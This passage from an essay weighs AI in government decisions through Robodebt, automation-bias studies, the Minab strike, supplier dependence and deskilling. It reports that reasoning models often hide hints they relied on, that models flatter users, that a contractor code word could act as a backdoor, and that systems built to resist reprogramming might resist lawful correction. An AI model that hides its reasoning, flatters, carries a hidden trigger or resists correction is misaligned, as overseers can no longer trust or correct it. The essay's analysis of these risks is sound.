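Better access for outsiders would help. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff and has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The staff ties need not have affected METR's findings, which were unflattering, but the point about authority is strong. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found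 most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the evidence could help other developers. A bank can't withhold its accounts from its supervisor for that reason, because the supervisor has a legal right to see them.

### Reasons and signatures

People affected by a government decision often have a right to know why an official made it. In Australia the common law gives no general right to reasons, but the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 lets people request them for many federal decisions. The official normally has 28 days to reply and must set out the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. In *Wingfoot v Kocak* (2013), a case about medical panels under a different statute, the High Court held that a statement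 of reasons must explain the actual path of reasoning.

This is a problem for AI, which can write a respectable justification for almost any decision in seconds. If an official just accepted a model's recommendation, the official's own reasoning explains little, and the model's account of its reasoning may be wrong. Anthropic tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may disclose more of their reasoning, but a court would need evidence of that.

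Requiring an official to sign a decision doesn't ensure that the official considers it. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia set aside a minister's personal decisions to cancel two men's visas because he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two files together, too little time to consider them properly.

The opposite problem came up a year later in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. A computer-generated letter from the tax office appeared to excuse a man from interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum, which he did. Most of the judges held that the office had never decided to excuse him, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding. The legal requirement for human thought therefore protected the government rather than the citizen. Parliament can change such rules. Social security legislation already allows computers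 to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's, but that doesn't ensure anyone can explain them.

Reviewing AI recommendations properly takes a lot of labour. If a system prepares 1,000 recommendations a day and an official needs 20 minutes to consider each one, the department needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to review them. That is still far fewer than the 375 it would need if officials handled the cases without AI, at three hours each. But a department that had counted on replacing all 375 would be tempted to cut each review from 20 minutes to two.

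### Whether officials catch a bad recommendation

Human review is useful only if reviewers disagree with the machine when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should prompt doubt. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for this bias, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about teachers after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

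In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow a bad rating from either source if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants had become cautious after a recent scandal in which Dutch tax officials used an algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

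*'Just Like I Thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied 124 Dutch police officers who used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference.

Results from medicine are worse. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) combined several studies and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26 per cent. A doctor who would otherwise make mistakes in 20 per cent of such cases would make them in about 25 per cent.

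Officials also agree with machines very often in practice. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An audit by the organisation Eticas found that officers kept its rating in 95 per cent of cases. That alone proves little, because an officer should usually agree with a system that is usually right. But an experiment with one imaginary case can't show how people's attention changes after a thousand correct recommendations.

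The Dutch experiments suggest a danger other than blind obedience. If officials follow advice mainly when it confirms what they already think, and a model tends to tell users what they want to hear, its advice will make officials more confident but no better informed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government automating an unlawful rule. Welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the government compared these reports with tax office records of their annual income. If the figures differed and the person did not supply enough evidence of their earnings, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

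Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned $500 a fortnight all year. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar above $150, the system would calculate an overpayment of $175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would receive a demand for $2,275 despite owing nothing.

Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually also checked with employers. The new system left most of that checking to the recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. A royal commission later heard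 from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The people already involved were able to find the fault without a better analyst. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) records that government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal sent to cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on the debts, warned senior managers that the system was getting them wrong. That same year, Terry Carney, a tribunal member, began ruling that debts based on averaging were invalid. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's upper level, whose decisions were generally published, and it kept using the method until November 2019.

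The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. A current language model would probably spot the error if someone described the rule to it, but the government's lawyers had spotted it too, which limits how far this supports the argument for AI. Automation mattered because it let a government that had ignored its lawyers' advice repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times with little human work on each case. It also spread responsibility so thinly that ministers, senior officials and lawyers could each say that someone else had approved the scheme.

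### The strike on a school in Minab

Responsibility for a much deadlier decision is still in dispute. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and other accounts put the number of children killed at 120 or more.

American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that helps select targets, when they struck an Iranian school. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, reported that old satellite images, poor intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), in a partisan newsletter, relays this report. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site,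 according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders can't determine whether the software was at fault.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have been able to make it well. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work in parallel on such a campaign and may have approved some targets long before.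 An inquiry would need to establish how long the person spent on it, whether they saw the date of the images, and whether they had the authority to wait for new ones. If the images were out of date, a careful human using the same file might have made the same mistake.

US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An AI check could well catch an old photograph that a tired analyst misses. But there is little evidence so far that military AI protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that harm to civilians had increased, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. Harm can rise for many other reasons during a war, so this does not show that AI caused the increase.

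### Machines that outsiders can inspect

Supporters of AI in government can answer that human officials are hard to scrutinise too. An official who refuses a benefit claim may not know that the claimant's accent affected the decision, and nobody can rerun the interview with a different accent. An auditor can run 10,000 old claims through an AI system, run them again with only the names changed, and count how many answers change. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), but said it holds only if regulators make companies and agencies keep the data and let others examine it.

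Shulman expects cheap AI to let a watchdog check a billion official claims, so that every major government decision could get the review that only a few scandals get now. A journalist could report an independent AI system's assessment of official figures alongside what the minister and the opposition said about them. An agency that lied about the result would be easy to expose, because anyone could repeat the check.

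This is a good argument, and Robodebt partly supports it. The fault was a single rule applied to everyone, so it was far easier to describe and prove than 433,000 separate misjudgements would have been. But outsiders must be able to see the rule. Members of the public could not easily learn of Carney's decisions, because the tribunal did not routinely publish rulings from its lower level. The royal commission recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

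A large language model is harder to inspect than Robodebt's arithmetic. Auditors can test what it does, but no one can read its rule as they could read a formula, and the supplier may change the model after the audit. An agency could guard against such changes by keeping the exact version it used and a record of every input. It would then have better evidence about its decisions than most offices have about decisions made by staff who have since retired.

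### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Governments depend on people who can refuse what they are asked to do. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe and did not act on it. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, commandos from an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

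Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that nobody does either is less than one in 20,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If machines do most of the work and the order needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Real people's choices are less independent, since fear can silence everyone at once, and most of those who ran Robodebt carried on. Still, a ruler who needs fewer people is less likely to encounter someone like Walters.

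Shulman described the military version of this danger to 80,000 Hours. Democracies survive partly because soldiers and police might not join a coup, and automated forces would remove that obstacle unless they were designed to preserve it. He wants such systems to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise a plotter could remove that safeguard. Rival parties would audit the systems together, and a large majority would have to approve the systems' motives. He also suggested very fast judicial review and perhaps more frequent elections while technology is changing quickly.

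His proposals would be hard to carry out. Shulman noted that in several Latin American crises, the president and congress each claimed to be acting lawfully and the army chose between them. An automated army would face the same choice, and whoever wrote its rules would in effect have made it years earlier. A system that resists unlawful changes might also resist a lawful correction by mistake. Joint control can also lead to deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission, one of Shulman's models, can have no more than three of its six members from one party, and it often deadlocks over election complaints. A deadlock over how to correct a faulty army would be much more serious and could be disastrous.

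Bullock and colleagues are also concerned with the civilian side. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that liberty needs a state and a society of roughly equal strength. AI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan" by making surveillance cheap and automating decisions now left to individual officials. It could also push the country towards an "absent Leviathan" if companies and other groups gained so much from AI that the state lost its authority over them.

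Discretion matters because it lets a caseworker bend a rule that would produce an absurd result or delay one that looks unlawful. When a system takes over the cases, that discretion passes to its designers, who are fewer and never meet the claimants. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, including tools that protect privacy, and institutions in which humans keep meaningful control. They also recommend new ways for citizens to take part and rules that can change with the technology.

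Their second danger is a reason not to reject AI altogether. A tax office with only human staff might be unable to follow the affairs of companies with a million digital accountants, and weak government also leaves people unprotected. Not every refusal by an official is admirable, since officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. The aim should be to preserve officials' ability to refuse clearly unlawful orders without giving each office a veto over all other orders.

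### Suppliers and successors

A ministry that replaces its staff with AI also depends on the AI's supplier. A few companies make the strongest models, and most of the chips that run them are in the United States. A supplier could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves overnight. Shulman imagined a worse case, in which a contractor's code word makes the American military work for the contractor. He pointed out that an aircraft maker such as Boeing would gain much less from sabotage.

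Suppliers also make political choices. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's list of costly decisions by Anthropic includes a clash with the US Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. A company that refuses a government might block an abuse, as Walters did, but it might also block a legitimate policy, and voters didn't choose its directors and can't remove them.

A government can protect itself by regularly testing a second supplier's system and keeping its own data in a form that other suppliers can use. It could also run a freely downloadable model on its own chips. Nobody could withdraw that model, but the best downloadable models are somewhat weaker than the leading commercial systems and come mainly from China, which raises the problem of backdoors again.

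The best fallback is people who can still do the work without AI, and they need practice to learn it. Junior officials learn to judge evidence partly by summarising it and having a senior colleague correct their mistakes, but AI is well suited to writing those summaries. If a ministry takes on 100 juniors a year and one in ten eventually becomes an expert, cutting the intake to 30 would reduce the number of new experts from ten a year to three. The shortage might not show for 15 years, and by then the ministry would also have fewer people able to check the AI.

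There is early evidence of this in the private sector. Using American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Other economic changes may explain part of the fall, and government hiring follows different rules.

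Experienced people may lose skills as well. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced an AI aid. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may account for some of the fall.

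### Which objections apply to which role

The strength of these objections depends on whether a system analyses, advises or decides. The ratings are rough judgements and assume a decision as important as closing schools.

| Objection | Analysing | Advising | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors or bias | Moderate: others can repeat the calculation | Serious: an omitted option or risk is hard to notice | Serious: the decision may take effect before anyone looks |
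| Flattery | Slight if the question is fixed beforehand | Serious: the system learns what the minister wants | Slight: there may be no one to please |
| Duty to give reasons | Slight: the official can cite the analysis as evidence | Serious if the official accepts the advice unread | Severe without a clear law and a human appeal |
| Loss of people who can refuse | Slight to moderate: fewer people see the facts | Moderate: fewer people hear of the plan early | Severe: an unlawful order may need almost no one |
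| Dependence on a supplier | Moderate: another system can redo the work | Moderate: a second system can give its own advice | Severe: the service may stop or change overnight |
| Loss of training posts | Severe: juniors learn by doing this work | Moderate | Serious where caseworkers later become managers |

A government worried about accountability would therefore start by using AI for analysis, but this use would also do the most harm to the training of future experts. The government could limit the harm by having juniors analyse some questions before they see the machine's answer. That would use up some of the time saved, but it would train the people who have to check the advice and give the ministry a regular test of the system.
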